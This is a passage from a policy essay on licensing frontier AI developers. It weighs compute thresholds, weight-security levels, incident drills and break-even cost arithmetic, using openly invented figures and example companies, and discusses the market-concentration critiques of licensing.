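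Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why a legislature might want a fixed line despite the mistakes it produces. Lawmakers who set the driving age at sixteen know that age is only a rough guide to who will drive responsibly. They could have officials judge each driver's maturity instead, but officials make mistakes too. The fixed age is worth having if its mistakes do less total harm than the ones officials would make without it.

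The same comparison works for AI models. Suppose developers build 100 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and that missing a dangerous model costs 50 times as much as reviewing a harmless one. These invented results compare a compute threshold with officials who decide case by case:

| Method | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 3 | 13 | 163 |
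| Officials with unreliable tests | 4 | 5 | 205 |
| Officials with better tests | 2 | 5 | 105 |

The threshold works better than officials' judgment when their tests are unreliable, but worse once they have better tests. The lack of validated tests is therefore part of the case for a fixed threshold, and that case weakens as tests improve.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers set it before anyone drives. With a standard such as "drive safely", an officer or a court decides what the law required after the driver has acted. People are more likely to comply when they can look up what the law requires before they act.

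Writing a rule in advance costs money because somebody has to study cases that may never arise. If the research for a good rule costs $10 million, and each decision under a standard costs $1 million more than under the rule, the rule pays for itself after ten decisions. An AI regulator with a dozen applicants a year would need ten months to make ten decisions, and by then the rule might need rewriting. The better argument for fixed rules in AI is that developers can commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run before officials see the result, so they need to know beforehand whether they must have a licence.

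### Whether a compute line has this defence

Speed limits are easy to defend because faster cars do more damage, and that relationship doesn't change from year to year. Training compute has no such stable relationship to ability. If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, a fixed compute threshold is like a speed limit in a country where cars become six times heavier every year, so that a crash at 12 miles per hour does as much damage as one at 30 did the year before.

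Ball and Ramakrishnan accept proxies in principle, since the law uses them all the time. But they point out that no machine learning research suggested that models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP were especially likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe.

A drafter can still argue about roughly where the line should go by comparing how bad the two kinds of mistake are, though not usefully about whether 10²⁶ is a better number than 1.1 × 10²⁶. If missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one, officials should keep lowering the threshold as long as doing so brings in at least one dangerous model for every 50 harmless ones. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, lowering it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would have added 53 models by the end of 2026. If just one of them was dangerous, the benefit of the change would roughly equal the burden of the extra reviews. Nobody knows whether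 one was, and the ratio of 50 is invented, but people can at least argue about both figures.

A threshold can also be justified without knowing where danger begins. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two colleagues proposed that developers register any model larger than the largest then available. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that this threshold marked the point at which governments could no longer see what companies were building. That is a good reason to set the threshold near the frontier and to move it as officials learn. But developers would only have to disclose information, without meeting any standard, and officials' ignorance is a much better reason to question a company than to refuse it a licence. Compute is also an imperfect guide to what officials don't know, because a small model built by a secret method may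 be as unfamiliar to them as a huge one.

### Lines in the other conditions

RAND's security levels are easier to defend than compute thresholds. Level 3 is meant to stop a criminal gang and level 4 a state agency, so a drafter can justify the choice of level by naming the attacker a developer must be able to stop. RAND gives these attackers round-number budgets, but changing $1 million to $1.2 million would barely change what a developer had to do.

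A minimum number of people on duty can be derived from the workload. Reporting deadlines, look-back periods and pass marks for drills are more like speed limits, in that a range of values is sensible and it matters most that every developer has the same one. For a first incident report, one hour would be too short and a year far too long. A rule that reserves 10% of research compute for safety has no such range, because nobody has shown that 10% is better than 2% or 40%.

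A requirement for a documented risk process can hide its thresholds, because the statute may contain no numbers while each developer's framework contains test thresholds that the developer chose itself.

### When a condition is worth its cost

Suppose a condition costs C a year and removes a share r of the risk of a disaster that would do L of damage. If the disaster has probability p in any year, the condition prevents p × r × L of damage on average. It breaks even when that equals its cost:

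p = C / (rL)

Suppose a licensing condition costs $200 million a year and halves the risk of a disaster. If the disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the condition is worth having only if the yearly chance of disaster without it is above 40%. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the chance need only be above 0.4%. A condition that cost $5 million a year and halved the risk of the larger disaster would break even at 0.01%.

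Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster at 0.05%, 1% and 10%. The highest estimate is 200 times the lowest, but all three experts should support the $5 million condition. They would split over the $200 million condition, because the first expert's estimate is well below 0.4%. Officials would then have to decide which expert was right, which requires the risk estimate they could not get from capability tests. Somebody who put the chance at one in a million would not support even the $5 million condition.

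A condition that looks cheap may be expensive once C includes what the public loses by waiting. If a $5 million review delays a model by a month, and people would have gained $300 million from using it in that time, C is $305 million and the break-even probability rises to 0.61%. A regulator can reduce the cost of delay by examining the company between releases, as it could with drills and staged attacks.

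### How little anyone knows about r

The share of risk that a condition removes, r, matters as much as the condition's cost, but people rarely measure it. The next table gives the break-even probability for a $100 billion disaster under three values of r. The first two costs in the table come from earlier examples, and the third is invented.

| Yearly cost | Removes 50% of the risk | Removes 5% | Removes 0.5% |
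|---|---|---|---|
| $4.5 million (nine people sharing duty shifts) | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| $29 million (29 staged attacks) | 0.058% | 0.58% | 5.8% |
| $200 million (a major security upgrade) | 0.4% | 4% | 40% |

If the staff on duty remove only 0.5% of the risk, they reduce risk less for the money than a security upgrade that costs over 40 times as much and removes half of it. A low cost can justify a condition despite disagreement about p, but the condition may still remove too little risk to be worthwhile.

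For weight security, a drafter can at least break r into parts. If a fifth of the risk comes from stolen weights, and level 3 would prevent half of the thefts, then r is 10%. A $200 million upgrade would break even at a yearly probability of 2%. Staged attacks give officials some evidence about how many thefts the defences would stop. The one-fifth is a guess, but a security expert can say what would make it higher or lower. Breaking r into parts is much harder for a reserved share of compute, because the benefit depends on what the researchers discover with it.

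The benefits of conditions also overlap. If good security and an alert duty team would each halve the risk independently, both together would remove 75% of it. The one the regulator adds second removes only 25% of the original risk, so its break-even probability is twice what it would have been alone. Officials who add up the separate benefits of six conditions will overestimate how much the licence reduces risk.

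A size threshold by itself has an r of zero. Its value comes entirely from the duties that apply to developers above it, so officials should judge the threshold and those duties together.

### Two similar applicants

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that without clear guidance, policymakers should not expect officials to apply terms such as "dangerous capabilities" uniformly. Two more invented developers, Dogwood and Elm, show how officials could make mistakes.

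Two companies, Dogwood and Elm, each apply for a licence to release a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both say in their applications that they monitor every training run, but each has left about 3% of its runs unmonitored. At each company, an engineer emailed a manager about the gap before the company applied. Dogwood's manager read the email and forgot about it, while Elm's manager never opened it. The executives who signed the applications didn't know about the gap.

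Under the draft fitness rule, officials may refuse a developer that knowingly made a false statement, but "knowingly" can be read in different ways. One official might decide that a company knows whatever its managers have read, and refuse only Dogwood. Another might decide that it knows whatever its managers have received, and refuse both companies. A third might consider only what the executives knew, and clear both.

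The companies' safety frameworks are just as similar. Both call for stronger filters if a model scores above 60% on a test of biological knowledge. Dogwood's model scored 57% and Elm's scored 58%. An official who trusts the test would find both frameworks adequate, and one who thinks the evaluators gave the models too few tokens would reject both. If Dogwood's file goes to the first official and Elm's goes to the second, only Dogwood passes.

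Suppose officials in general would approve 80% of applicants like these at each review, and an applicant has to pass both. If different officials decide each review independently, each company has a 64% chance of getting a licence. The chance that one succeeds and the other fails is:

2 × 0.64 × 0.36 ≈ 46%

Officials would have had much less room to treat Dogwood and Elm differently on training compute or drills. If both companies detected 17 of 20 planted incidents and the pass mark was 18, both would fail.

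### Trying out the remedies

Regulators could publish more detailed criteria, such as a rule that a company knows whatever the responsible manager has received in writing. Dogwood and Elm would then get the same result, since both managers had received the email. But officials would be treating a manager's failure to read an email as a lie, and companies might tell engineers not to write down their worries. This rule removes discretion, but like other fixed rules, it will sometimes give the wrong result.

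Schauer describes a way to soften such a rule. American judges appear to treat most legal rules as strong presumptions, following them even when they would prefer a different result and departing from them only for a very strong reason. A licensing authority could similarly excuse Elm if the company proved that nobody had read the email. To avoid favouring Elm, officials would have to publish the exception and apply it to later applicants.

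Written reasons would have let Elm find out that officials had judged the two companies differently on adequacy, though they would not have prevented it. If Dogwood's decision explained why officials had accepted the 60% threshold, Elm could ask why they had rejected the same threshold in its own framework. Elm would need to read Dogwood's decision to do this, but Dogwood will want to black out anything about its model. De Mooy notes that American export control officials have managed a similar conflict for decades. They published the encryption key lengths that triggered the controls and kept their methods of assessment secret.

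De Mooy would also limit officials to five decisions: approval, approval with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. A short list makes decisions easier to compare, because officials cannot invent a special arrangement for each company. De Mooy also wants a public log of waivers and extensions, which would help outsiders notice if the same few companies kept getting them.

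A regulator can check its consistency by giving the same files to a second panel that does not know what the first one decided. Suppose the panels agree on 10 of a year's 12 applications, or 83%. That sounds reassuring, but two panels that each approved 90% of files at random would agree almost as often:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

Because there are so few real applications, the regulator should also give panels invented ones. Some could come in pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as whether the company has criticised the government. If panels refused the critic much more often, officials would have evidence of bias that real applications could not provide, since no two real companies are that similar. Panels could still agree on whether a framework is adequate and be wrong, so these checks help detect arbitrary decisions but don't strengthen the weak link between the criteria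 and harm.

US legislators would have another reason to be precise, because *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that procedural due process requires the government to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models.

### The case against licensing without tests

Drug regulators make a company test its drug and then use the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, argue that this combination of compulsory tests and a power to refuse distinguishes drug approval from other barriers to market entry. Drug regulators usually know which side effects to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they will happen. On this view, a licensing authority for frontier AI that could refuse licenses but had no reliable tests would mainly be a barrier to market entry.

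A critic could add that officials will choose conditions because they are easy to check. Suppose Cedar, the large invented developer, declares its compute accurately, protects its weights at level 3 and has never misled officials. It passes its drills, has two qualified people on duty and follows its framework. But its new model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and a patient user can get around the filters. Cedar gets its licence unless somebody tests the model or its filters and finds this out. The public might be worse off than without licensing, because customers could take the licence as a sign that the model is safe.

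Licensing may also protect the companies that already lead the market. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency to license AI efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* (2026) reports a warning from the investor Joe Lonsdale that the safety rules promoted by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly. His warning is more credible because he has invested in Anthropic and might profit from an oligopoly, though he also backs other technology companies. Critics of a proposed slowdown among the largest companies similarly told Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, that it could strengthen the leaders just as others are trying to catch up.

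The arithmetic partly supports them. If meeting the conditions costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with a $10 billion budget would spend 0.5% of it on compliance, while an equally careful company with a $250 million budget would spend 20%.

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues more broadly that having few developers is itself dangerous. If thousands of applications run on one company's model, attackers can use the same flaw against all of them. The paper also argues that a licence probably wouldn't contain dangerous abilities for more than a few years. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 a year. More recent estimates for frontier models show much faster declines, so the argument that containment would be temporary is stronger now than it was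 in 2023, when the paper made it.

*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning. The board, which used to regulate American airlines, approved no new trunk carriers (major airlines) in 40 years. But it controlled routes and fares, and it required newcomers to show that the public needed their service. After Congress began removing those controls in 1978, many new airlines started flying, although they still needed safety certificates from the FAA. An AI statute could make the licence more like the safety certificate by forbidding officials to consider whether the market needs another developer.

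Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can increase incumbents' power, and suggest subsidies to reduce the cost for smaller organisations. The regulator could also fund audits and staged attacks through a levy on all developers in proportion to their spending. Safeguards would still be expensive under both measures. A company with a dangerous model needs strong security whatever its size, so even a good licence will exclude some companies that cannot afford that security.

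### What the alternatives assume

Supporters can reply that a licence based on capability tests would also need unproven judgements, such as the choice of pass mark and token budget. But a test of whether a model can help make a weapon at least concerns a relevant ability, and even a poor measurement of that ability may be more useful than a precise count of something less relevant.

Deciding not to require a licence also depends on a judgement about risk. If a government rejects a licence condition that costs $5 million and would halve the risk of a $100 billion disaster, it is in effect judging that the yearly chance of that disaster is below 0.01%. Hadfield describes Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as sure that AI threatens humanity's existence, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, as sure that this is ridiculous. A government that does nothing until they agree is in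 practice acting on LeCun's view.

But this reply doesn't show that any particular condition is a good one. A regulator could use it to defend a rule that every developer must paint its data centres green, since the alternatives also rest on unproven judgements. Refusing a licence also harms a particular company, which can fairly demand better reasons than a legislature needs for not regulating at all. Anderljung and colleagues accept a burden of this kind, since they consider licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. The supporters' reply is most persuasive for inexpensive conditions that let a developer go ahead as soon as it complies.

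### What each condition can support

Model size can justify light duties, such as notifying officials, accepting inspections and reporting incidents, but not refusing a licence, because a large model may be harmless. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is no longer defensible as the only trigger, because frontier models now fall below it. Combining a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with a spending test would miss fewer frontier models, but regulators would have to review more harmless ones.

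Weight security is the least arbitrary of the six criteria. Level 3 is a reasonable minimum for every covered model, and officials could withhold a licence until a developer reaches it. Level 4 is harder to defend as a requirement because it costs so much that officials would again have to justify it by how dangerous the model is.

Incident detection is also worth requiring, since a drill with a planted incident gives every developer the same chance to pass. Failing a drill is good grounds for closer inspection, and failing repeatedly is grounds for suspending a licence. Officials should give much less weight to a pass than to a failure.

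Officials can reasonably refuse a license to a developer that has deliberately lied to them or defied an order, because they rely on the developer's records to check almost everything else. They shouldn't refuse a license because they have a poor opinion of the developer's culture or it filed a few reports late.

Safety staff who can stop a job are cheap enough to require even if they remove only a small share of the risk. A drafter should not require licensees to reserve a share of compute until there is evidence that doing so helps.

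A developer should lose its licence if it repeatedly ignores the framework it filed. Officials can also reject a framework that leaves out something the statute requires, or order repairs when experts get past a filter the developer promised would hold. They have much weaker grounds for refusing a licence just because a test threshold of 60% seems too high. Elm lost its licence that way, and Dogwood kept the same threshold because a different official read its file.
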